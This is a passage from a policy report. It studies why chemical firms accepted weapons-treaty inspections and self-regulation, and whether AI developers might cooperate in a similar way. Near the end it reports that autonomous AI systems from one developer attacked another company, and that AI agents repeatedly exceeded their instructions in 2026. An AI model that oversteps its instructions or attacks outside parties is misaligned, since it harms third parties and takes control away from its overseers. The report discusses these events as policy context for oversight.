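| Chemical process accidents, and others involving a breach related to the programme's codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
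| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 (not significant) |

These figures imply that Responsible Care prevented 69 percent of serious accidents, which is hard to accept. The accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first, so they cannot be more frequent, yet the model estimates their rate without the programme at 6.70 and the rate for all accidents at only 4.31. The first two results are also significant only at the 10 percent level, rather than the usual 5 percent. When the researchers instead matched each member's plant with similar non-member plants, they found 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants, a reduction of roughly 30 percent. This smaller effect is more plausible, and they estimate that it would still save $180 million a year.

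Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast with pollution by comparing what each improvement costs a firm with what the firm gains. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its staff and raises its insurance costs, so the company benefits from preventing one. Much of prevention consists of managers attending to safety, which Responsible Care encouraged by having chief executives sign annual reports and answer to their peers. Workers have good reason to cooperate because they risk injury. Cutting emissions often means redesigning a process or buying treatment equipment, and the firm may gain nothing from doing so if the chemicals are unregulated.

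The safety gains may not have lasted. In a conference paper, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) ran a similar model on data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference between members and non-members. They suggest that the benefit was limited to the early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. Their results also raise a doubt about the earlier study, because the share of hazardous air pollutants, which Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had used as their instrument, did not significantly predict membership in the later data.

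### What outside certification added

If members polluted more because nobody checked on them, the mandatory outside audits should have helped. Two research teams, with two people in common, tested this, one on emissions and the other on accidents. Both used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at non-members' plants over the same years. This cancels out anything that affects both groups alike, such as a recession or a new law.

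*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), a draft of the emissions study, reports that the typical member's plant cut its toxic air emissions by about 46 percent after certification, while the typical non-member's plant cut them by about 50 percent. Comparing emissions in pounds can make the programme look successful, because the average member's plant released about 96,000 pounds more each year than the average plant outside the programme before certification and only about 38,000 pounds more afterwards. But members' plants had more to cut, so the same percentage reduction removed more pounds.

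*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions across a variety of models. An earlier draft contained a hint that members had begun to do better in 2009 and 2010, the last two years of data.

In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants belonging to 566 firms over the same years and also found no significant effect on accidents. This is weaker evidence than the emissions result because serious accidents are rare. In the 2014 version's larger sample, members' plants had 32 accidents in the ten years before certification became mandatory and 23 in the six years after. Even if certification had prevented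 one accident in four, the researchers might have missed the effect.

They also lacked membership data for 2002 to 2004. The American Chemistry Council refused to provide its membership records despite their repeated calls and emails, so they had to assume that firms listed both before and after the gap had been members throughout.

Like the peer reviewers before them, the auditors checked management systems, not results. That alone does not explain the finding, because ISO 14001, on which the ACC modelled its scheme, does not set emission limits either. Yet Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies in which plants with ISO 14001 certificates cut pollution more than others. One difference may be that firms choose to seek ISO 14001 certification, whereas every ACC member had to pass the audits, including those with no interest in improving.

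### Self-regulation without sanctions

King and Lenox attributed the weak results to the lack of penalties. One CMA board member described the association's approach to its slower members as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Without penalties, poor performers can join a voluntary programme to hide among better ones, and members can adopt the rules only on paper. Membership then makes it harder for outsiders to tell a careful company from a careless one. It may even help a careless company after an accident, since the company can point out that it followed accepted practice.

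The association was not free to be much tougher, because competition law often limits how far firms may punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. King and Lenox therefore proposed that sanctions should come from "informed outsiders" who have the access to judge a firm's performance and no commercial stake in the result. These might be regulators, independent certifiers, or journalists and campaign groups with good data.

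Their main comparison was with the American nuclear power industry. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backs up the institute. The institute has twice passed its findings to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) calls nuclear power an unusually effective case of self-regulation and links its success to the regulator's power to revoke licences and the constant threat of stricter rules. Membership of the institute is also closely tied to the industry's mutual insurer.

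Cooperation is also easier in nuclear power than in chemicals because the industry has far fewer companies and regulation limited the competition between them. King and Lenox presented the need for sanctions as a hypothesis drawn from a single programme. Later studies support part of it. The ACC brought in informed outsiders in 2005, but their audits did not measurably reduce emissions. If sanctions were missing, they would probably have to depend on how much a plant pollutes, which neither the audits nor the threat of expulsion did.

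### The defenders' reply

Supporters of Responsible Care can argue that comparing members with non-members misses much of the programme's effect. Its codes required members to audit their suppliers and customers and train them where necessary, so some of the benefit should have gone to firms outside the association. Higher standards among the big companies may also have led neighbours and regulators to expect more of all firms. If so, the faster improvement of non-members after 1990 was partly due to the programme, even though it makes the programme look like a failure in the studies.

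King and Lenox had expected Responsible Care to have some effect on non-members. They suggest that the programme may have spurred non-members more by directing critics' attention towards them than by teaching them. But over the same period, a new emissions register let the public see for the first time what each plant was releasing, and federal air pollution rules were getting stricter. None of the studies can separate these causes.

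Defenders can also argue that Responsible Care spread know-how and changed managers' attitudes, and that these effects may take years to show up in emissions. The accident results give this argument some support, but there is less evidence for it on pollution. King and Lenox cite an earlier study of 16 plants in which Responsible Care most influenced firms that already had an environmental programme, so the advice may not have reached the companies that needed it most.

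The emissions data also have limits. Firms report their own releases, so if members reported more carefully than other firms, they would look dirtier by comparison than they were. The EPA investigates anomalies, and *Essays on Responsible and Sustainable Finance* (2024) cites research that found only limited evidence of over- or under-reporting. Plants that fall below the reporting thresholds drop out of the register. *Grow and Pollute but Invest and Clean* (2026), which uses the same data up to 2023, counts such a plant as emitting nothing that year, but acknowledges that nobody has verified this. The register also doesn't cover emergency planning or relations with neighbours, which were part of Responsible Care.

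The industry's own statistics do not settle whether Responsible Care changed what firms do, because they do not adjust for selection bias. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Metrics Illustrate Meaningful Industry Progress* (2024) described members as four times safer than American manufacturing as a whole and three times safer than the chemical industry overall, but members are mostly large companies that might have been safer anyway.

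The emissions figures also change from year to year. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported that members' releases of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2 percent since 2017, while 14 percent more plants were reporting them. The 2025 edition reported a fall of 6 percent. For sulphur oxides, the 2024 edition reported a 45 percent cut in emissions, while the 2025 edition reported a 39 percent cut in emissions intensity (emissions relative to output), which can fall even when total emissions rise.

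### Theft and diversion

All of these studies measure toxic releases or accidents, not theft, sabotage or the diversion of chemicals to weapons, which are the concerns of the Security Code. The certification studies cover years when the Code was in force and audits included security, but a plant could lose a drum of thiodiglycol every month without changing the studies' data.

A similar study of security would need a record of thefts and suspicious losses at each plant, including plants outside the ACC. King and Lenox said that even their pollution study would have been almost impossible in many industries, because it depended on unusually thorough public reporting. The ACC's $27 billion figure for its members' security spending doesn't measure how many thefts occurred.

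The contrast between accidents and pollution offers a rough guide to what such a study might find. Guarding a tank against thieves is like preventing an explosion, since the company protects its own property and staff, and a voluntary code may be enough to focus managers' attention on it. Turning away a customer whose order looks suspicious is more like cutting emissions, because the company loses the sale and most of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

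## Why the chemical firms cooperated

The Office of Technology Assessment gave three reasons why the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) began in 1978 to support a ban on chemical weapons. The CMA's members no longer earned money from the weapons, and they preferred to influence a treaty while governments were still writing it. They also expected good publicity from supporting a ban, and serious damage to their image from opposing one.

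The companies may have cooperated because they made no weapons and did not want to be associated with them, because the treaty was good for business, or because governments were going to act anyway and the burden was small. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations about other industries. American drug companies provide a test, because they supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and then resisted routine visits under a similar agreement on biological weapons.

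### Weapons the firms no longer made

A ban on chemical weapons takes no sales from a company that doesn't make them, but the company can be badly hurt if the public connects its name with poison gas. The industry's own explanation is close to this. Fred Webber, the CMA's president, told the Senate in 1997 that the industry had a special responsibility to prevent the diversion of its products. *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2008 paper by ICCA, the worldwide association, for a conference reviewing the treaty, described the industry's support as "full and unconditional".

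That support has lasted. Dooley, the head of the American Chemistry Council, said in *ICCA and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2016 speech to the OPCW's members, that an association must support the treaty to belong to the ICCA. His council had just joined the American Chemical Society, a scientific body, in condemning the use of chlorine against Syrian civilians. Chlorine makes drinking water safe for millions of people, so its producers have good reason to object to its use as a weapon.

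The timing also fits. The industry lobbied against a ban soon after some of its companies had made poison gas, and supported one after they had stopped.

But a dislike of chemical weapons does not explain why companies let inspectors in, since the CMA could have endorsed a ban without endorsing visits to its members' plants. In the same speech, Dooley objected to some of the OPCW's work on chemical safety and security because it might imply that the industry was unsafe and that national regulators were failing. He wanted the OPCW to keep to the terms of the treaty.

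Supporting the ban in public was also the easy choice. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment thought American producers were unlikely to oppose ratification openly, because the public so strongly favoured a ban. Companies' public statements are therefore weak evidence of why they cooperated.

### A reputation shared by the whole industry

Even a careful company has reason to worry about its competitors' safety. Barnett and King's 2008 study of the American chemical industry, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, compares an industry's reputation to a shared resource such as a fishery. Each boat gains by taking more fish, but all of them suffer when the stock collapses. Similarly, a company can save money by neglecting safety, but an explosion at its plant also hurts its competitors, because outsiders cannot easily tell which companies are careful.

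Governments and insurers may also treat an industry as a single group. The US government could not tell which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the clean-up. After Bhopal, insurers became wary of all chemical operations, including those that posed no danger to the public.

Barnett and King tested the theory with share prices. They studied 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. They measured how far the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations had moved from their expected levels five days after each accident.

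A company that had an accident lost about 1 percent of its value on average. Before Bhopal, a typical accident also cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1 percent, and afterwards almost nothing. In the late 1980s, a competitor worth $5 billion could expect to lose about $55 million from an accident at another company's plant.

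Barnett and King suggest that Responsible Care helped by making accidents at members' plants less alarming. Members had told their neighbours about the hazards in advance and helped one another to respond, so an accident gave investors less new information. But when another company had an accident, members were no better protected than non-members. A company could stay outside the programme, avoid its costs and get the same benefit, so every company had a reason to free ride on the others' work.

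One strength of the study is that it covers the years before and after both events. Barnett and King also checked whether investors had simply begun to forget Bhopal, and found no good evidence that they had. But other things about the industry changed after 1989, and they take no position on whether these losses led the companies to create Responsible Care. They also studied accidents rather than weapons, and nobody has measured what happens to other companies' share prices when one firm turns out to have supplied a poison gas programme.

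The theory explains why the industry publicly supported the Convention's ban better than it explains why the industry accepted inspections. The OPCW keeps its inspection reports confidential, so inspections do little to show the public which companies are careful.

### The commercial advantages

The companies that joined the talks early obtained rules they could accept, such as managed access and declarations that gave broad ranges instead of exact figures. Whole industries were also exempt from the reporting rules. At the 1997 hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Joseph Biden said the exemptions covered makers of explosives, hydrocarbons and polymers (the basis of plastics), and plants that produce chemicals by biological processes.

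The companies also wanted their foreign competitors to bear a fair share of the burden, so in June 1991 they proposed inspecting a much wider range of plants. They were still pressing for this in 2008, when the ICCA welcomed inspections of OCPFs, the numerous plants that make unlisted chemicals, because these would reach more countries. It also complained that over half of the treaty's members had not passed the necessary laws, so some plants went undeclared.

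But the ICCA's support had limits. It saw routine inspections as a way to build confidence rather than detect violations, and wanted governments to use challenge inspections to pursue any suspected violations. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so following this advice would in practice leave companies with only light, routine inspections.

Exports gave the companies another reason to support the treaty. Members may not sell Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members. The treaty allowed sales of Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members for three years, with certificates, and then banned them. Sales of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members still require a certificate that the buyer will not use them for a prohibited purpose. Governments designed these restrictions mainly to push reluctant states into joining, but the restrictions would have applied to the United States if the Senate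 had rejected the treaty. *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, which a White House working group issued during the ratification debate, cited a CMA figure of $600 million a year in potential lost sales.

That was about 1 percent of the $60 billion of chemicals the industry exported each year. The loss could have been severe for a company that specialised in listed chemicals, but for most it would have been small or nothing. The threat also came too late to explain why the CMA first backed a ban, since the trade penalties came from the Reagan and Bush administrations of the 1980s and early 1990s. The penalties better explain why the CMA campaigned so hard for ratification in 1997.

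The companies may also have hoped for easier exports. In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment thought that the treaty might eventually loosen American export controls on trade with other members, which would give the industry "a strong incentive" to support it. By 1997, officials and the CMA were assuring the Senate that the controls would stay. The companies may have given up this hope by then, or they may have avoided mentioning it because the committee suspected the industry of wanting to sell chemicals to Iran.

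### The smaller firms that objected

Some chemical companies did not see the treaty as good for business. Sterling Chemicals told the Senate that just preparing for and managing one inspection would cost it at least $200,000 to $300,000. It also feared that American environmental and safety officials accompanying the inspectors would look for violations of their own agencies' rules. The Office of Technology Assessment had already concluded that the reporting rules would add little to large companies' paperwork but would be a proportionally greater burden on small ones.

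Most of the treaty's burden fell on the CMA's own members. According to the White House fact sheet, about 140 companies had to file more than a simple form, and a large proportion of them belonged to the CMA. This makes it doubtful that the large companies supported the treaty because it would hurt their smaller competitors, a cynical reading close to Donald Rumsfeld's.

Small companies also disagreed among themselves. *Business backs the CWC*, by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, quotes a letter of support from the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 260 members were typically small businesses, though some members may have disagreed. The National Federation of Independent Business, the main lobby for small firms, said the treaty would not affect its members. Kevin Kearns, who spoke for mostly family-owned manufacturers, called this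 irrelevant because most of the federation's members were businesses such as luncheonettes and insurance agencies.

Size therefore explains the split less well than the kind of secrets a company had to protect and how familiar it was with the rules. Protecting its secrets mattered far more to Dixie Chemical than to the bulk producers. Wayne Spears, the maker of plastic pipe fittings, first heard of the treaty from a senator and did not know what he would have to report.

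### A treaty that was coming anyway

In the late 1980s, the companies that followed the negotiations faced a choice between a treaty that suited them and one that did not. The CMA did more each time governments came closer to acting, first in 1987, after the Soviet Union had accepted inspections, and again in 1997, when the treaty was about to take effect.

The burden on industry was also small. Biden told the Senate that 11 American facilities would come under the Schedule 1 rules, fewer than 35 under Schedule 2, and about 100 under Schedule 3. The Commerce Department expected inspectors to visit about 40 commercial sites a year. Chemical firms were already used to visits from environmental and safety regulators.

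But nothing forced the Senate to approve the treaty, as its long delay in approving the Geneva Protocol had shown. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, a study of the biological weapons talks, considers the industry's endorsement crucial to the Senate's approval. If he is right, the companies helped bring the United States into the treaty and were not simply accepting something they could not prevent.

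Cooperation was a light burden partly because the firms had helped shape the rules. Without the CMA's advice, the declaration forms might have been longer and the inspections more intrusive. The companies may have joined the talks because of government pressure and asked for terms that served their commercial interests.

### The drug makers and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1979 an accident at a secret military institute in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk caused an outbreak of anthrax, and Iraq later produced biological bombs and missile warheads. In 1995 the treaty's members began negotiating a supplementary agreement, called a protocol, that would let them check one another's compliance.

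Germ weapons are much harder to find than chemical ones. Mustard gas or sarin matters in a war only if a large plant makes it by the tonne, while a few kilograms of dried anthrax bacteria could be enough. The same kinds of equipment can grow dangerous microbes or make vaccines, antibiotics, beer and yogurt.

The protocol would have required countries to declare their most relevant facilities. It also provided for challenge investigations, which would follow an accusation, and visits to declared sites, which would not need one. Some visits would be random, and others would clear up doubts about a declaration. The negotiators clearly modeled the protocol on the Chemical Weapons Convention and copied its managed access rules almost word for word.

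The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), which represents the large American drug companies, had urged the Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention. In May 1996 it also endorsed the aims of the biological protocol, but it would accept only challenge inspections and wanted three-quarters of the governing council to approve each one. Under the chemical convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

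Its main worry was that its members would lose valuable secrets. Tucker reports that one set of DNA sequences, from the engineered microbe that makes human insulin, had been valued at more than $1 billion. Someone who stole a microbe could grow more of it and would already have much of the process, while an inspector who watched a chemical reactor would still have to reconstruct the process.

The companies also feared for their reputations. Gillian Woollett of PhRMA told Seachrist, a reporter for the trade publication BioWorld, that a company could lose its good name if a bad protocol linked it to biological weapons. Seachrist reported that industry officials argued the visits would achieve little, because a weapons maker with advance notice could quickly flush its equipment with bleach. They objected to declaring how many fermenters a plant had, since the number could change from day to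 day.

Supporters of the protocol had answers to some of this. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors found purchase records showing that the government had imported 17 tons of material for growing bacteria that it could not account for. Cleaning a plant with bleach would not have removed those records. Douglas MacEachin, a former senior CIA official, argued that visits were useful even if they caught nobody, because a government that expected inspectors would avoid its declared plants and have to build a secret one, at extra risk.

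In *Allergic Reaction*, a 2001 article in favour of the protocol, Rosenberg also points out that drug companies already admitted inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration and from countries that imported their products. These inspections were far more intrusive than the proposed visits. But a company must accept such inspections to sell its drugs, and the protocol offered no such reward.

The best evidence on trade secrets came from trial visits. Other countries, mostly American allies, reported 12 of them to the negotiators, and half involved several countries or foreign observers. According to Rosenberg, the conclusion of every trial was that visits would strengthen the treaty and that companies could protect their confidential information. The governments that ran the trials mostly wanted a protocol, so they were not neutral, but the results match the OPCW's experience. In 2008,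 after 11 years of chemical inspections, the ICCA reported no major problems with the protection of business secrets.

The United States submitted no official trial reports. A congressional bill of November 1999 called for a series of trials at American companies during the talks. In February 1994, Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under a separate arrangement between the United States, Britain and Russia. The State Department handled the visit poorly, and the industry became warier of foreign inspectors.

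The American government could not agree on what it wanted either. The Defense, Energy and Commerce departments preferred a less intrusive system, while the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the president, preferred a stronger one. The United States therefore said almost nothing in the first three years of talks. In September 1997 PhRMA pressed the White House to adopt a position that would protect its interests. The White House adopted a position in January 1998 without consulting PhRMA. It rejected random visits but proposed visits to clarify declarations, which PhRMA also disliked.

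Tucker contrasts this with the chemical talks, in which the American delegation had invited the CMA to advise it from 1978. He warned that the antagonism between the drug companies and the government could keep the Senate from approving the protocol.

Relations did improve somewhat. In 2000, members of PhRMA's committee and of the Federation of American Scientists published a joint article, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000). They agreed on declarations, challenge investigations and managed access, and proposed that American law should let a plant's own managers, not the government, decide what inspectors could see. They still disagreed about visits made without an accusation, which the scientists thought essential and the industry thought not worth the risk to its secrets and reputation.

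In March 2001 Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian chairman, presented a complete draft that gave the drug companies much of what they had asked for. It exempted most of their plants from declaration, ruled out sampling during ordinary visits, and let the host country control access. In some ways it was milder than the Chemical Weapons Convention. The industry's associations neither endorsed nor attacked it. Rosenberg thought they were keeping quiet to avoid conflict or blame.

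That July Donald Mahley, the head of the American delegation, told the negotiators that the United States rejected the draft. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* recounts how the talks quickly collapsed in mutual blame. The United States objected that the protocol was too weak, threatened military and commercial secrets, and might undermine export controls. Ten months earlier, Mahley had told Congress that the chemical inspections showed how to protect confidential information. In 2010, according to Dando and Whitby (2025), he called the Chemical Weapons Convention an "albatross" around the neck of the talks because so many people had treated it as the model.

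Drug companies were only partly responsible for this outcome. The Defense Department and the CIA had secret research on defences against germ weapons, which inspections might have exposed. Rosenberg accuses American officials of encouraging the industry's complaints and hiding their own concerns behind them. The industry was also divided. CSIS (2004), a report from a Washington research institute, describes how more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from American drug companies later drew up detailed plans for trial inspections. They built on the work of earlier industry experts who thought inspectors could do their job without exposing trade secrets.

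### What the drug makers' case suggests

The drug companies had no biological weapons to sell, endorsed the ban on them and cared about their reputation, yet they wanted to keep inspectors out. These factors alone therefore don't explain why the chemical companies cooperated. Chemical companies in the late 1980s probably had little to fear from inspections because their industry already had a poor reputation, whereas vaccine makers wanted to protect a good one.

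Commercial interest explains their behaviour much better. PhRMA had little to lose by supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the treaty's reporting rules exempted production by biological processes. OPCW inspectors might visit a plant that made drugs by ordinary chemistry, but they would have no routine reason to inspect the fermenters that held the most valuable microbes. The biological protocol was aimed at those fermenters.

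Staying out of the protocol would also have done American companies little harm, since the 2001 draft contained no binding trade restrictions like those in the chemical treaty. And inspections might have been spread unevenly. Sweden proposed 50 random visits a year, divided equally among five regions, but many developing countries wanted inspectors to go where the most declared plants were, which would have been mainly in the West. The chemical companies had faced the same problem and worked to solve it in their own treaty.

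Comparing American drug companies with European ones helps isolate the role of governments. Many of the European companies belonged to the same multinationals as the American ones and had similar secrets, yet Rosenberg reports that they cooperated with their governments on policies that supported the protocol. Most European governments wanted random visits, while the US government was divided and then hostile. The American companies had little reason to bargain for a better protocol when their own government might not accept any.

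This is the best evidence that companies cooperate when they expect governments to act, but it is thin. Rosenberg was campaigning for the protocol and names no companies, and the Europeans never had to open their plants to the new inspectors. The American industry was also the largest and most advanced in the world, so it may have had more to lose. Still, the case favours the view that companies cooperated mainly because of government pressure, and that commercial interest limited what they would accept. Having no weapons to sell made cooperation possible but did not cause it.

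### Six conditions for cooperation

The two cases, one industry that accepted inspection and one that mostly resisted it, suggest six conditions that make an industry more likely to cooperate. Two cases can't show how many of these conditions an industry needs, or whether a strong condition can make up for a weak one.

| Condition | Chemical companies | American drug companies | Support in the record |
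|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Firms do not sell the banned thing | Met by 1978 | Met | Strong, but not enough by itself |
| 2. They share one reputation | Met, and the reputation was bad | Partly met, but a reason to avoid visits | Mixed |
| 3. They help write the rules | Met from 1978 | Mostly unmet until the late 1990s | Moderate |
| 4. Rivals are bound too | Mostly met | Partly met | Moderate |
| 5. Trade secrets can be protected | Met for most, doubtful for specialty makers | Unmet, in the companies' view | Strong |
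| 6. Governments are set to act anyway | Met by the late 1980s | Unmet in the United States | Strong, but hard to separate from the others |

The industry's history supports the idea that cooperation depends on firms not selling the banned product. It opposed a ban on chemical weapons, then supported one half a century later. Much else changed in that time, but it is hard to imagine the CMA campaigning against something its members sold.

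An industry's shared reputation affects its companies' share prices, but nobody has shown that it led any company to accept an inspector. Reputation may encourage companies to accept inspections mainly when their industry already has a bad name and inspections look like a way to improve it. When an inspection looks like an accusation, companies concerned about their reputation have a reason to refuse it.

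Tucker's comparison is the main evidence that helping to write the rules makes companies more willing to follow them. The 1997 Senate testimony also supports this, since several objectors had taken no part in the talks and misunderstood the treaty. But governments may find it easier to consult an industry that already agrees with them, so involvement could be a result of cooperation as well as a cause. PhRMA got much of what it wanted in the 2001 draft but still did not endorse it.

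Since at least 1991, companies have asked for their rivals to be bound by the same rules, and the free riding around Responsible Care shows why. However, the evidence is mostly what companies said they wanted. The proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention would have bound European and Japanese drug companies too, but American drug companies still did not support it.

Fear of losing trade secrets distinguishes bulk producers from Dixie Chemical, and chemical companies from drug companies, more clearly than size does. Cooperation depends on whether companies believe the protections will work. Twelve foreign trials had found that they would, but American drug companies had no official trials of their own to go by, and their most vivid example was the Pfizer visit.

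The theory that firms cooperate when they expect governments to act fits the timing of the CMA's commitment in 1987 and the contrast between European and American drug companies. An industry can also change this condition more easily than the others through its own behaviour. The CMA's endorsement made American membership of the chemical treaty more likely, while PhRMA's objections gave a divided government another reason to delay.

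## The case that AI firms could cooperate in the same way

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, let people from outside organisations work inside their companies and examine systems the public never sees, though no law required it. The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in 1988 and took another 15 years to require outside audits, so anyone who expects AI firms to cooperate can point out that these two firms have started much faster.

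The optimistic case relies on three of the six conditions. AI firms suffer from one another's scandals, they have helped write the rules that apply to them, and the US government has shown it will act against them.

### Who draws the parallel

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by the arms control researchers Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, makes the most direct comparison with the OPCW. It proposes a new inspectorate for a future AI treaty, modelled on the OPCW "especially for industry participation". The paper uses a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre covering 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. When only two countries sign a treaty, they almost always inspect each other. Treaties with many members use inspectors from an international body about 47 percent of the time, roughly ten times as often. Hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard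 to coordinate, and governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

The three researchers ask what inspections an AI treaty between the United States and China would need, not whether the two countries would ever agree to one. Their proposal therefore does not predict that companies will cooperate.

In *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, Sofi (2026), a policy researcher at Virginia Tech, reports that Anthropic advertised for a "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High-Yield Explosives" with at least five years' experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence. OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar job. The people in these jobs test whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Sofi compares them with a treaty body's verification officers, but notes that they answer to a company's board. Sofi wants the law to make firms submit these tests to an outside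 body with the expertise to judge them, and wants formal channels between AI developers and the OPCW.

Sofi doubts that voluntary arrangements will survive competition, so the proposal involves legal duties. But the job advertisements also support a more hopeful reading. The CMA was useful to diplomats in Geneva because its members employed people who understood both chemistry and the treaty, and AI firms are now hiring people with similar expertise.

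Von Knebel, whose study of Responsible Care ends with lessons for AI standards, is encouraged by how much the programme changed. It began with self-ratings and later required audits, which suggests that weak rules for AI could also be strengthened over time and that it may be better to start early. He also warns that the American association let the programme "go stale" in the late 1990s, and quotes the view that such a programme needs a review every five to seven years. AI would need reviews far more often than that.

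He would also adapt the chemical industry's strategy for AI by concentrating on the most influential developers. Responsible Care had to win over many companies, but a few developers dominate advanced AI. Their small number may make cooperation easier, as it did among nuclear power operators.

Some of the rewards that drew chemical firms into Responsible Care could also work for AI. Insurers offered discounts of up to 30 percent on cover for environmental damage, depending on how fully a company had implemented the programme. Von Knebel suggests that liability for harm from advanced AI could be a particularly strong incentive. More troublingly, one study he cites found that members received fewer, and possibly more lenient, planned inspections from regulators. A similar reward might attract AI firms, but the public would then be relying on a voluntary programme to replace the inspections.

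### A reputation in common

In 2026, autonomous AI systems belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the details shook the industry. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and called on every frontier developer to do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise on 12 September.

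From late August, new cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions appeared every week or two, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). The cases involved both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, and the demands that followed were for independent checks on AI companies in general.

At the end of September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke at the White House about the need for public confidence that the technology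 works as intended. Chemical executives talked about public confidence in much the same way after Bhopal.

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that a scandal at one firm puts pressure on the others. Anthropic may have made its promise to stand out from OpenAI, and OpenAI may have matched it so as not to look worse. Such ordinary competition for a good name could still raise standards, but only while customers, staff or officials noticed the difference. A study of how one AI firm's accident affects its rivals' share prices, like Barnett and King's study of chemicals, would help to settle which motive matters more.

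### Rules that the firms helped to write

The Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the AI industry's closest equivalent to the old CMA. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines aviation and nuclear power, where industry consortia have been key to better safety, and concludes that bodies like the Forum could use AI firms' expertise in a similar way. But unlike the nuclear operators' institute, the Forum has no regulator backing it.

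Firms have had more influence through governments. In May 2024, 20 AI companies signed the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with industry and foreign rules, judges that the text probably came out of negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the Seoul summit. The commitments were among the lightest of the nine frameworks CSIS compared.

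American state laws followed a similar course. California's first attempt, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have placed duties on auditors and suppliers of computing power. The industry fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a much lighter law, S.B. 53, which mainly requires developers to publish how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. CSIS found that across the states, too, the strictest bills failed and the ones that resembled what companies already did became law.

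The firms did not all want the same thing. In 2023 OpenAI called for governments to license powerful models. In 2025 Anthropic published a proposal for legislators under which the largest developers would disclose their safety practices, and it later endorsed S.B. 53. Anthropic's proposal was the only one of the nine frameworks without rules on protecting models from theft or intrusion.

Compulsory outside evaluation was the hardest point to settle. California legislators put it into a bill and then took it out. New York legislators did the same after fierce opposition, but Illinois kept it.

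| | Signed | Takes effect | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, S.B. 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Optional; developers disclose whether they used it |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Optional; developers disclose whether they used it |
| Illinois, S.B. 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Independent audit every year from 2028 |

The Illinois dates come from two briefings, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

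The chemical companies also bargained for rules they could accept, so AI firms' success in softening these laws does not show bad faith. But the CMA ended up supporting compulsory inspection by outsiders, which AI firms' lobbying helped to remove from two of the three state laws. How developers behave once the Illinois audits begin will be better evidence of their willingness to cooperate than anything they have signed so far.

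### What Washington did in June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group of users access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of weaknesses in major operating systems on its own. The Trump administration had until then been trying to remove AI rules, but Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, now said it was considering an order under which such models would go through a safety process before release.

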